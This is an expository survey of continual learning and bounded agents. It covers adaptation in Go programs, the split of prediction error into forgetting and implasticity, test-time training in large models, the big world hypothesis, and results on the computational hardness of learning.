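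The tracking version won 62.5 per cent of 200 games when the patterns covered only single points, 80.5 per cent with patterns up to 2 × 2, and 86.5 per cent with patterns up to 3 × 3. It also used less than half the processor time in training. Its lead grew as the number of weights rose from 75 to 178,518, whereas it should have shrunk if tracking merely made up for a shortage of weights. Koop suggests that single-point patterns draw too few distinctions for even the tracking version to find good moves. The usefulness of temporary weights depends on the features they combine. The comparison also mixes adaptation with planning, because the tracking version used the rules of Go to practise the positions that might come next.

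Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012), in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go*, applied the method to the 9 × 9 board with about a million patterns. Retraining from the current position took seconds and improved the program by around 500 Elo points compared with using weights learned once in advance. A player with a 500-point lead should score about 95 per cent. The program also did better than a basic version of Monte Carlo tree search, then the leading method, given the same number of simulated games.

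General knowledge still helped somewhat. The Dyna-2 algorithm keeps two sets of weights, a long-term memory that it learns from complete games and a short-term memory that it learns afresh from the current position. Koop reports that Silver tested a program with this design against the weakest setting of GnuGo, an open-source Go program. Silver's program won 5 per cent of games with only the long-term weights, 18 per cent with only the short-term ones and 32 per cent with both. With ten times as much practice before each move, the combination won 57 per cent of its games against GnuGo at full strength.

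Later Go programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, kept the weights of their neural networks fixed during a game and adapted to the position through a tree search. Research on large language models has since revived retraining for the case at hand.

### Two ways to lose information

An agent with a full memory can take in something new only by giving something up. Kumar and colleagues turn this trade-off into an exact division of the informational error, the part of the prediction error that comes from what the agent state leaves out. Let F stand for all future observations, O(t) for the latest observation and U(t) for the agent state after it. If the inputs are independent of the past, and the agent states and observations together form a stationary process, then in the long run

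error = I(F ; U(t−1) | U(t), O(t)) + I(F ; O(t) | U(t))

The first term, *forgetting*, is the useful information that was in the old state but is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. The second, *implasticity*, is the useful information in the latest observation that the agent failed to take in.

Suppose an agent can store only one toss of the earlier coin, which lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7. Its error is 0.10 bits per toss whether it keeps the first toss forever or always stores the latest one. If it keeps the first, it never forgets anything, so all of its error is implasticity, whereas if it stores the latest, all of its error is forgetting. If the coin's bias changed from time to time, the latest toss would be more useful than the first, so replacing the old toss would be better.

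Both terms count only information that helps to predict the future and that later observations will not supply again, so an agent makes no error by forgetting a pattern that never returns. Much research on continual learning instead tests how accurately a system still performs its old tasks, whether or not they will come up again.

### How fast to follow a drifting quantity

The best balance can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a quantity θ drifts at random while the agent receives noisy readings Y of it:

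θ(t+1) = ηθ(t) + V(t+1)

Y(t+1) = θ(t) + W(t+1)

The number η, between 0 and 1, is the persistence of θ, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly θ drifts. V and W are independent normal noise. V has variance 1 − η², which keeps the overall variance of θ at 1, and W has standard deviation σ. The agent stores one number, U, and updates it after each reading:

U(t+1) = U(t) + α(Y(t+1) − U(t))

A small step size averages over many readings and reduces noise, but it leaves the agent relying on old values of θ. From the derivation by Kumar and colleagues, the best step size is α = 1 − x, where x is the solution between 0 and 1 of

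x + 1/x = η + 1/η + (1/η − η)/σ²

Solving this for several cases gives the following step sizes.

| Persistence η | Noise σ = 0.5 | Noise σ = 1 | Noise σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The agent should adapt more slowly if the quantity drifts more slowly or the readings are noisier. The last three readings make up 85 per cent of U at a step size of 0.47, and 57 per cent at 0.25.

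Continuing to adapt can reduce prediction error considerably. With η = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, an agent that settles on the long-run average of θ predicts the next reading with a mean squared error of 1.25. An agent that makes the best possible prediction from U has an error of 0.78 with a step size of 0.05, 0.45 with a step size of 0.47, and 0.53 with a step size of 1, which uses only the latest reading. Even an agent that knew θ exactly would have an error of 0.25, because the readings are noisy.

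Kumar and colleagues prove that the best step size is the same for every limit on the agent's memory. They model the limit by adding a rounding error to every update, just large enough to restrict how much information U can hold about the past. At the best step size, U without rounding contains everything the past readings can contribute to the next prediction. An agent with less memory therefore does best to store the same number more coarsely.

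This holds only when the capacity is fixed. If the size of the rounding error is fixed instead, the best step size increases with that error, because a larger step size makes old rounding errors decay faster. The model also leaves out the resources needed to find the step size. A method such as IDBD must store β and h as well as U, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how an agent should divide its memory among them.

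### Test-time training in large models

Most machine-learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them. In *test-time training*, the system adjusts itself to each new case before answering, and usually discards the adjustment afterwards. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces the idea to statistical methods of the 1970s. The paper's reason for adapting is the same as in the Go experiments: a fixed model has to be ready for every possible input, although only one will come next.

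Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how much a learner can gain by adapting. The best line through y = x² between −1 and 1 is flat and has a mean squared error of 0.09. A line fitted only to the part of the curve within 0.1 of the point of interest has a mean squared error ten thousand times smaller over that part. The second line is as simple as the first, but it only has to fit a small part of the curve.

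Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, propose that large models benefit from extra training for each test case because they are too small to represent everything in their training data accurately at once. Many earlier tests couldn't show whether this was the cause, because the extra training also brought in new information or prepared the model for an unfamiliar kind of data. Hübotter and colleagues therefore used test cases of a familiar kind. Before asking for each prediction, they trained the model again on the training examples most similar to that test case.

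In the image tests, the researchers retrained only the last layer, so the model could only change how it combined its existing features. Accuracy rose from 78.33 to 79.39 per cent on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and from 98.57 to 99.01 per cent on handwritten digits. When they applied each of ten of the specialised last layers to the whole test set, accuracy fell to 77.04 per cent on ImageNet and 36.38 per cent on the digits. As the proposal predicts, the specialised models did better on their own case but worse in general.

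It also predicts that larger models will gain less. Hübotter and colleagues found this for both kinds of image and for the Qwen2.5 language models. Before each test, they trained the language model for one step on each of 50 similar texts. The largest language model they could retrain had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have.

Their theory assumes that a model represents many concepts with fewer features, and that only a few concepts matter for any one input. In a simplified example with d₁ concepts and d₂ features, a single linear rule for all inputs has an average squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁, compared with 1 for a rule that always outputs zero. With 4,096 concepts and 512 features, the error is 0.875. A rule for one neighbourhood has to get only a few concepts right, and can be fitted with a modest number of examples. The ImageNet data gave some support for this.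 About 180 of the extracted concepts were active in a typical neighbourhood, but a local rule restricted to about 40 of them performed just as well as an unrestricted one.

A shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger models also make fewer mistakes for adaptation to correct. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) measures both the gain and the share of errors removed on school-level mathematics problems. The gain fell from 13.19 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters to 4.93 points for one with 70 billion. But for models with 32 billion to 235 billion parameters, the method still removed between 41 and 54 per cent of the errors. The ImageNet improvement above removed about 5 per cent of errors, and the one on digits removed 31 per cent. The mathematics method leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't test whether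 weights can be put to better use, but it shows that a model can gain from adapting at test time for reasons other than a shortage of parameters.

Another result only partly fits the proposal. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that practised on 40 competition problems without seeing the answers. The training rewarded it for agreeing with the most common of its own answers. It improved on those problems and on a separate competition, where pure specialisation should not have helped. The same training on about 17,000 problems raised performance at first and then lowered it.

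Models can also adapt through examples in the prompt. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on sorting bank customers' queries into categories. The larger model did better with small and moderate numbers of examples. The smaller one caught up as the number rose, as one would expect if examples can make up for missing capacity, but the larger model's performance dropped with the most examples.

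There is good evidence that limited capacity explains the gains from test-time adaptation where Hübotter and colleagues tested this most directly, with fixed features and familiar data, but it does not explain every gain. Their method also needs a large memory outside the model. In the language tests, it searched a store of 210 million text sequences that took up 1.3 terabytes, whereas the agent on the black and white ring adapted using a single stored number.

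### When tracking does worse

If successive observations are unrelated and the best answer is fixed, continuing to adapt only adds noise. Suppose a learner takes independent readings of a quantity that never changes. With a step size of 0.47, its predictions have a mean squared error 31 per cent higher than if it knew the quantity. With a step size of 0.25, the excess is 14 per cent. If the learner instead averages all its readings, the excess shrinks towards zero, provided it has enough memory to store the average accurately.

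Noise causes similar trouble for test-time training, which Hübotter and colleagues warn may learn slowly or not at all when many labels are wrong. The number of neighbours the model trains on acts much like a step size. With too few, the model fits chance patterns in the data, and with too many, it uses capacity on examples barely related to the test case. An intermediate number worked best in their ImageNet experiments.

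A neural network may also lose its ability to learn, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks and found that they gradually became no better at learning new ones than a shallow network. Repeatedly and randomly resetting a small share of little-used units prevented the decline. These networks decline because the training method itself stops working well, whereas implasticity, as Kumar and colleagues define it, can arise even in an ideal agent because its memory is full. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which larger networks both forgot less and kept more of their ability to learn. Restoring plasticity is not always the most useful remedy. A memory helped the mushroom-gathering agents of Tang and colleagues more.

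Many companies avoid the problem by starting again. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a firm that forecasts electricity prices trains a new network from scratch at the end of each month, using the previous twelve months of data. The new network has no accumulated damage, but it doesn't benefit from the computation spent on earlier networks, and it can't learn anything that takes more than a year of data to discover. Test-time training in the style of Hübotter and colleagues also prevents damage from building up, because the system returns to the same general model after each case. However, the system has to repeat the training if the same kind of case comes up again.

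## Would a larger agent stop needing to adapt?

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton doubt that a learner could become large enough to hold everything it needs and so stop adapting. Their *big world hypothesis*, the subject of their 2024 paper, is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, and will remain so however large agents become.

### A claim about the world and a piece of advice

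In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. The same reasoning suggests that better hardware won't close the gap between an agent and its world, since other agents run on computers too and the world grows more complex as hardware improves. Sutton took a similar view in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a programme for building long-lived agents that interact with "a vastly more complex world".

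Javed's own version is more cautious. In a talk summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed applied the hypothesis only to "many problems". In these problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent could not represent the best way to act even with infinite data. This is an empirical claim that may be true of running a household and false of noughts and crosses.

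In the talk, Javed also described methods that learn continually and need little computation as promising in a big world. An agent with a fixed number of operations per step has to divide them among its weights, so a method that needs ten times as many operations per weight as another can only use a network with a tenth as many weights. Javed also reported that some algorithms that work well when the network is larger than the problem fail when the network is smaller.

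Sutton's argument for continual learning depends not only on the size of the world but also on a second premise, stated in the same interview, that at any time an agent is in one particular part of the world and can fit its approximation to that part. Suppose a world contains a million coins with different fixed biases, and the agent can store estimates for a thousand of them. If a machine picks a coin at random before each toss and announces which one it is, the agent may as well learn a thousand biases and stop, because any other thousand would be equally useful. If the machine instead tosses each coin ten thousand times before moving on, the agent does better to learn the current coin's bias and discard it later. The world is the same size in both cases, so its size alone doesn't justify learning continually.

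### How quickly more memory helps

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) defines the size of a world relative to the agent's memory. One of N possibilities is true, and it never changes. The agent receives independent signals about which one is true, guesses after each signal, and never finds out whether it was right. The agent has M memory states, and the world is small if N/M is small and big otherwise.

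The earlier coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.7. An agent with two memory states can store the last toss and guess from that, and it will be right 70 per cent of the time. An agent with three states can have a sure state for each answer and an undecided state. It leaves the undecided state after any toss, but leaves a sure state only on a small random share of the tosses that point the other way. As this share shrinks towards zero, the agent's accuracy approaches 84.5 per cent. If the share is exactly zero, however, the agent keeps whichever answer the first toss suggested, and its accuracy falls back to 70 per cent. The best agents of this kind therefore keep switching answers indefinitely, even though the coin's probability of heads never changes.

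The benefit of continuing to adjust quickly becomes negligible as memory grows. The table extends Leung's example to larger memories. The agent that settles keeps a tally of heads minus tails and permanently stops adjusting when the tally reaches the highest or lowest value its memory can hold.

| Memory states | Errors if the agent settles | Lowest errors if it keeps adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 15.5% |
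| 7 | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.0007% |

With fifteen states, which fit into four bits, an agent can stop learning about this coin and lose almost nothing. Leung proves a similar result for any finite number of possibilities. The lowest achievable loss is less than

K · r^⌊(M−1)/N⌋

where K and r depend on the world, r is less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For a fixed world, the loss therefore falls exponentially as memory grows. But the exponent depends on the ratio of memory to possibilities, so an agent whose memory doubles while the number of possibilities also doubles gains little from this bound. Whether larger agents outgrow their worlds depends on which grows faster.

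In a big world, the agent may do best to ignore some possibilities. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, each with a signal that is twice as likely under it as under either of the others. An agent with three memory states could assign one to each possibility and would be right half the time. If it instead never guesses the third possibility and uses all three states to distinguish the other two, it can approach 53 per cent. The second design is better than the first whenever each signal is less than three times as likely under its own possibility as under the others. Leung shows that ignoring a possibility is never optimal in a small enough world.

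### What it means never to stop learning

The three-state agent keeps moving between its states forever, but its rule for moving never changes. Whether it is still learning depends on what counts as learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) makes this choice explicit. Informally, it calls a reinforcement learning problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. The formal definition starts with a set of behaviours called a *basis*, where each behaviour is a complete rule for choosing actions given the history so far. A *learning rule* picks one behaviour from the basis after each new experience. For a neural network, the basis might contain one behaviour for every setting of the weights, with gradient descent as the learning rule.

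An agent stops learning, relative to a basis, if after at least one possible history, however improbable, it acts like a single member of the basis forever. The problem is continual if none of the best agents stops learning in this sense.

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent and environment there are infinitely many bases from which one can build the agent by switching, none of which contains the agent itself. The same agent can therefore count as learning forever or as having finished. Koop's agent on the black and white ring, which adjusted its own step size, never settles on a forecast. But if the basis consists of tracking rules with different fixed step sizes, the agent has more or less settled once its step size stays close to 4.8. (The main definition requires an exact match, but the paper also mentions a version that accepts a close one.)

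The definition also depends on which agents are available, because "best" means best among those agents. Suppose the basis consists of settings of the weights. In the earlier example of electricity prices with two seasons, the problem is then continual for networks that can hold only one season's pattern, but it stops being continual when a network large enough to hold both becomes available. Under this definition, a larger agent can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one without any change in the environment.

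In their separate work on bounded agents, Abel and colleagues define convergence in two ways, both relative to the agent's own states. The first concerns behaviour and uses the smallest number of states needed to reproduce everything the agent might do from a given time onward. The number never increases as time passes, and the agent's behaviour has converged when this number stops falling. An agent that settles on one arm of a slot machine needs one state. An agent that settles on a fixed response to each observation needs at most as many states as there are observations.

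Since the number is a whole number and can't go below one, every bounded agent's behaviour eventually converges in this sense. An agent that stores the last colour it saw on the ring always needs two states, so it has converged from the beginning, even though its forecasts keep changing.

The second definition concerns performance. An agent's expected future reward can differ between visits to the same internal state. The largest such difference is the *distortion*, and performance has converged when the distortion stops falling. Suppose an agent with a single internal state always bets on heads in the machine that secretly swaps two coins. Its behaviour is as simple as possible, but its next bet has an 89 per cent chance of winning after a run of heads and an 11 per cent chance after a run of tails. If performance gives more weight to rewards that come soon, the distortion stays above zero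 forever. In a Markov decision process, the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future, so an agent that always stores it has no distortion.

### An agent made from the same material as its world

Leung's agent could outgrow its world because its memory and the world were separate quantities. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a setting where this can't happen, because the agent is part of the world. The usual approach is to give the agent an explicit limit, such as a cap on the information it can store. They object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they rule out the gains researchers have made by building larger models.

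Their world is a *universal-local environment*. It is universal because it can run any computer program, and local because it consists of small parts that all follow the same rule, with each part's next state depending only on its own state and its neighbours' states. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of the eight cells around it.

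The agent is a finite machine running on some of these cells. Some carry its inputs, others its outputs, and the rest hold its internal state. If n cells hold the state, the state can take at most 2^n values. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when the outside world can affect the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states.

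Predicting a cell one step ahead requires knowing 9 cells, two steps ahead requires 25, and 1,000 steps ahead requires about four million. However large the agent is, predicting far enough ahead requires knowing a part of the world larger than the agent. The agent also needs a minimum number of cells to exist, and one step of its program may take many steps of the world, so it can't observe the world in full detail or keep pace with it.

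None of this makes adaptation worthwhile by itself. An agent on an empty part of the grid can ignore the rest. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give the agent a goal that rewards adaptation, which they call *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future given past)

Here "past" and "future" are the sequences of the agent's inputs and outputs before and after the present, with the future cut off at some horizon. K is *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. If the agent outputs only zeros, both terms are close to zero. If it outputs random bits, both are large and they cancel. Interactivity is high only when the future is complex but predictable from the past.

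Their first theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity C:

αC − constant < highest interactivity ≤ C + constant

where α is a fraction below 1. For the lower limit, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its recent history and the rest to search through possible futures for one that scores well. The upper limit comes from the idea that a machine can't generate behaviour more complex than itself.

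This upper limit holds when the agent's own actions determine its inputs, a condition that the theorem does not state. Interactivity counts inputs as well as outputs, and the world can supply complex inputs. If the world repeats a random pattern of a billion bits to an agent with ten bits of memory, the future inputs are complex but predictable from a long enough past, so interactivity is close to a billion bits, far above the agent's capacity.

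According to the second theorem, an agent seeking interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Kumar and colleagues had proposed these two properties as requirements for a simulated big world. The proof that stopping is harmful covers two cases. In the first, the agent freezes its entire internal state and can only react to its latest input, which is a much stronger condition than freezing the weights of a network. In the second, the agent has a policy and a predictor, and interactivity is redefined as the benefit of continuing to update the predictor, so it is zero by definition if the updates stop.

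Interactivity is also a doubtful measure of adaptation. A machine that endlessly repeats a random million-bit pattern would score about a million, because its past contains the whole pattern, but it doesn't adapt to anything. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptation a "speculative and philosophical" thesis.

### Testing an agent that sees only itself

No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the experiment used prediction errors in its place. The policy was a network that took its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produced the next one. A second network tried to predict the coming actions. At each step, the algorithm let the policy run ten steps ahead and compared two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that kept learning:

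interactivity ≈ sum of (frozen predictor's error² − learning predictor's error²)

The researchers trained the policy to increase this difference, which required actions that the frozen copy would predict wrongly and the learning copy could learn to predict.

They tried two kinds of policy, a deep network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and a deep linear network, which has several layers but no such units between them. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could follow for a while but not indefinitely. Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better.

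The gain from depth is hard to attribute to a larger agent. Apart from a rescaling of the output, a four-layer linear network can represent only what a one-layer one can, because successive linear steps combine into one. Depth must have helped in some other way, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that it lets the network change its function more quickly. The predictor was also linear, which favours policies with simple linear patterns. The researchers say that their training method can become unstable in deep networks, which might explain part of the difference for the ReLU networks.

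More importantly, the experiment had no outside world. The agent observed only its own actions, so all the change it had to follow came from its own policy. Because the task rewarded only continued learning, the results help show which networks can keep learning when a task requires it, but they provide no evidence that a large agent in an ordinary environment would have to.

### The case for building a larger model

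Many useful tasks may be small enough for an agent to master and then stop learning. Abel and colleagues give Go as an example when they set out their definition. Sutton accepts in the interview that programs can plan well in games and formal mathematics, where the rules are known. Leung's result is encouraging for such tasks, because a modest surplus of memory makes the loss tiny.

Larger models can also now do much that once required special treatment. McGill University's 2026 lecture slides, *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, list two objections to the big-world view: researchers who adopt it may be handicapping themselves, and it may conflict with the "Bitter Lesson". Sutton's own 2019 essay of that name recommends general methods that improve with more computation over methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. If computers keep improving, an algorithm designed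 for an agent with little memory and computation may solve a problem that will soon disappear. Sutton considers large language models a partial success for the essay's advice, because scale made them much more capable. But he expects their dependence on human text to limit them eventually, since the internet is finite and the world is far larger.

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, raises self-driving cars as a counterexample. Some companies train them mostly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. Javed replies that engineers have to compare the simulation with reality and repair it several times. If so, adaptation still happens, but people do it between versions of the car. This is a good reason to expect that some part of the system must adapt, but a weaker reason to think that the car itself should learn while driving, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and engineers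 can check an update before releasing it.

### Adaptation with fixed weights

Huang also points out that language models already adapt to their users. The weights hold general skills that are the same for everyone, and the context, the text the model is given, supplies what is specific to each user. Javed agrees that new context changes the model's state, but thinks this is not enough if the weights never change.

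Under Abel and colleagues' definition of agent state, the context is part of the agent, as the weights are, so a model that reads a correction and acts on it has updated its state. If the basis consists of settings of the weights, this model stopped learning when its training ended, but if the basis consists of fixed responses to the latest message, the model may never stop. A large model with fixed weights can still adapt in a faster and more temporary part of the agent, so fixed weights don't show that it can do without adaptation. Test-time training falls between adapting through the weights and adapting through the context.

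This does make a practical difference, because the context holds far less than the weights. A context of a million tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 17 million bits. A trillion weights of 16 bits each can hold about a million times as much. Once the context is full, the model must either forget something or fail to learn something new, like any other bounded learner.

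The weights also determine what the model can do with its context. As an example of a change that requires more adaptation, Javed describes a person who loses the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A model with fixed weights can make a comparable adjustment only if its training has prepared it to work out that adjustment from context.

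Javed warns that updating all of a network's weights on one new example damages what the network has already learned. The coding tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users before each update, but the update then has to balance one user's particular needs against everyone else's. Sutton proposes learning a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives, and continually adding new random units. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop this approach, which Javed expects to require training new models from scratch.

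## Which problems can be learned in principle but not in a feasible time?

A larger agent can store more of what it has seen, but it may still lack the time to work out what follows from the data. Learning requires examples, computing steps and memory. A problem may need little of one resource but an infeasible amount of another, and a learner that is short of one can sometimes compensate by using more of another. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

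### Trading examples for time

A spam filter might reject a message if it has a link and an unknown sender, or mentions a prize and lacks a greeting, or is short and entirely in capitals. This rule is a *three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula*, which is true if at least one of its three conjunctions is true. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 3^100 conjunctions, so there are at most 3^300 such formulas. By the PAC sample bound, about 3,300 examples are enough for an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

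The learner then has to find a formula that fits those examples. It can't try every formula, since 3^300 is about 10^143, and there is strong evidence that no method is fast in every case. Servedio sketches the proof, which turns a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a set of points, some of them joined by lines, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This puzzle is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP.

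The translation gives each point its own feature. Each point has a positive example in which its feature is 0 and all others are 1. Each line has a negative example in which the features of its two ends are 0 and all others are 1. If a colouring with red, green and blue exists, three terms fit the examples. The red term requires a 1 for every point that isn't red, and the green and blue terms work the same way. Conversely, a formula that fits gives a colouring, in which each point's colour corresponds to a term that accepts its positive example. Two joined points can't share a term, because that term would also accept the negative example for their line. If four points are all joined to each other, no formula fits, because two of them would have to share one of the three terms.

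A fast learner that always outputs three-term formulas could therefore be used to solve the puzzle, by giving it random draws from the list of examples and setting the allowed error so low that even one wrong answer would exceed it. So no polynomial-time learner of this kind exists unless NP = RP, which few researchers expect. RP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors in only one direction. Even if the true rule has only two terms and the learner may use a thousand, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an accuracy of 50.1 per cent unless NP = RP.

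Changing the form of the answer does help. A *3-CNF formula* is a list of clauses that must all be true, each with up to three alternatives. One can rewrite any three-term DNF formula in this form. For example, "(a and b) or c or d" becomes "(a or c or d) and (b or c or d)". The learner treats each clause as a single feature and strikes out those that the examples contradict, just as it does for conjunctions. With 100 features and their negations, there are 1,313,400 clauses of three different alternatives, and so 2^1,313,400 formulas. The table compares the two ways of learning the same rule.

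| | Output a three-term DNF formula | Output a 3-CNF formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples sufficient by the bound** | About 3,300 | About 9.1 million |
| **Computation** | No known method is fast on every sample | One pass, with at most 161,700 deletions per example |
| **Memory** | About 340,000 bits to store the examples | About 1.3 million bits, one for each clause |

The learner has used about 2,700 times as much data to avoid an infeasible search. The colouring examples show why the search becomes easier. A CNF formula that requires, for each line, a 1 at one end or the other fits these examples whether or not three colours are enough, so finding it doesn't solve the colouring problem.

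Nobody has shown that the extra data are necessary. Learning every possible 3-CNF rule requires a large sample, but the true rule here is always a three-term formula, and some undiscovered method might learn it quickly from far fewer examples. Servedio notes that Valiant's 1984 approach still has the best known running time for a fixed number of terms.

### Rules that no efficient learner can predict

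Cryptography provides rules that are hard to learn whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. A *pseudorandom function* has a short secret key, and anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time test can distinguish it from a function that assigns an independent coin toss to every input. Such functions exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

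A 128-bit key gives 2^128 possible functions, so the PAC bound is only about 920 examples. In practice 150 would nearly always be enough, since each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. But a learner that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

Valiant pointed out in 1984 that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function much better than by guessing. Suppose a learner could reach 60 per cent accuracy. Someone given a sealed box containing either a pseudorandom function or coin tosses could run the learner on the box and test its predictions on new inputs. Accuracy near 60 per cent would indicate a pseudorandom function, since nobody can predict fresh coin tosses more than half the time. The learner would then be an efficient test for telling the two apart, and by definition no such test exists for a pseudorandom function.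 The argument holds even if the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may choose further inputs. In terms of the earlier division of prediction error, an agent that has stored a few hundred examples has almost no informational error but an inferential error of nearly one bit per prediction.

Michael Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography to show that much simpler rules are hard to learn. In a small version of their main example, the public encryption rule is to cube a number and keep the remainder after division by 55. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ is 343, which leaves remainder 13. Decryption raises 13 to the power 27 and takes the remainder again to recover 7. Finding the exponent 27 requires factoring 55 into 5 × 11. Factoring is easy for a number this small but infeasible for a product of two very large primes.

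Anyone can encrypt their own messages and so collect as many correct examples of decryption as they like, such as "13 becomes 7". If a program could learn the decryption rule from these examples, an eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages. Learning the rule is not feasible, even with unlimited examples.

Raising a number to a large power takes a fairly complicated circuit. Kearns and Valiant simplified the rule by adding precomputed values to the input. Instead of 13 alone, the learner receives 13 and the remainders of its successive squares, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption now only requires multiplying 13, 4, 36 and 31, and the secret is which numbers to multiply. Anyone can compute the extra inputs, so the rule remains as hard to learn as before, but a Boolean formula of polynomial size can now express it. If inverting the encryption is hard, no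 polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such formulas. Under similar assumptions, they obtained the same result for finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states much like the bounded agents of Abel and colleagues.

### When no rule fits perfectly

A *halfspace* is a rule that adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold, as a simple credit score does. If some choice of weights fits all the data, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Halfspaces can also be learned in polynomial time if every label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong.

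Agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about the exceptions, is much harder. Servedio reports that unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time), no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a halfspace that is right on 51 per cent of the data, even when some halfspace is right on 99 per cent. Amit Daniely later proved a hardness result for learners whose answer need not be a halfspace. If no efficient algorithm can recognise when large random systems of parity equations are far from having a solution, then no efficient learner of any kind is guaranteed to do noticeably better than a coin toss.

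Dropping the realisability assumption raises the number of examples needed only moderately, but it can make an easy computation infeasible. A bounded learner in a large world usually has to learn agnostically, so it can't count on finding the best rule even in a simple class. It may still do well when exceptions to that rule are few or scattered at random.

### A small memory can make learning slow

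In the *parity* problem, each example is a string of n bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. Each example gives a linear equation, and about n of them usually determine the subset. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds it quickly. For n = 1,000, storing the equations takes about a million bits, or half that if the learner simplifies them as they arrive.

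In parity learning, each example is a random string of n bits, labelled by whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that a learner that receives these examples one at a time and has less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For n = 1,000 the threshold is 40,000 bits, although the hidden subset can be stored in 1,000 bits. A learner with little memory can wait for an example whose only 1 is in the first position, since its label reveals whether that position belongs to the subset, but such an example turns up only once in about 2^1000 draws.

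Unlike most results about computation, Raz's does not depend on unproved assumptions, and it holds even if the learner can compute for as long as it likes between examples. Leung's result on small and big worlds concerned how well an agent with limited memory does after unlimited experience. Raz's result adds that an agent may have enough memory to succeed eventually but still need an infeasible amount of experience.

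Gaussian elimination also depends on every label being correct. If each label has even a small fixed chance of being wrong, the errors accumulate as the method combines equations. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for learning parities with this kind of noise, and the best known algorithm takes time 2^O(n/log n).

### Choosing actions

Even an agent that knows the rules of its world, including every relevant probability, may be unable to compute what to do. If it can see the state of a Markov decision process, it can plan efficiently by working backwards from the last step. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete if the state is hidden, which makes it as hard as the hidden-mode problems described earlier. The agent's best action can depend on everything it has observed. With two actions and two possible observations,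 a plan for ten steps has to cover 1,023 situations, so there are 2^1023 plans. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that if the number of steps is unlimited, no program can always decide whether any plan reaches a goal with a given probability.

Learning to act can be harder than learning to predict. In 2022 Daniel Kane, Sihan Liu, Shachar Lovett and Gaurav Mahajan studied environments in which the best achievable future reward is a weighted sum of known features. Fitting such a sum to labelled data is ordinary linear regression. A modest number of interactions provides enough information to find good behaviour in these environments, but they showed that no polynomial-time reinforcement learner can find it in all of them unless NP = RP. In 2024 Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi used noisy parities to construct environments where exploring is harder than the matching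 prediction problem. They also showed that an efficient agent could not always succeed even if it had a solver that handled that prediction problem instantly.

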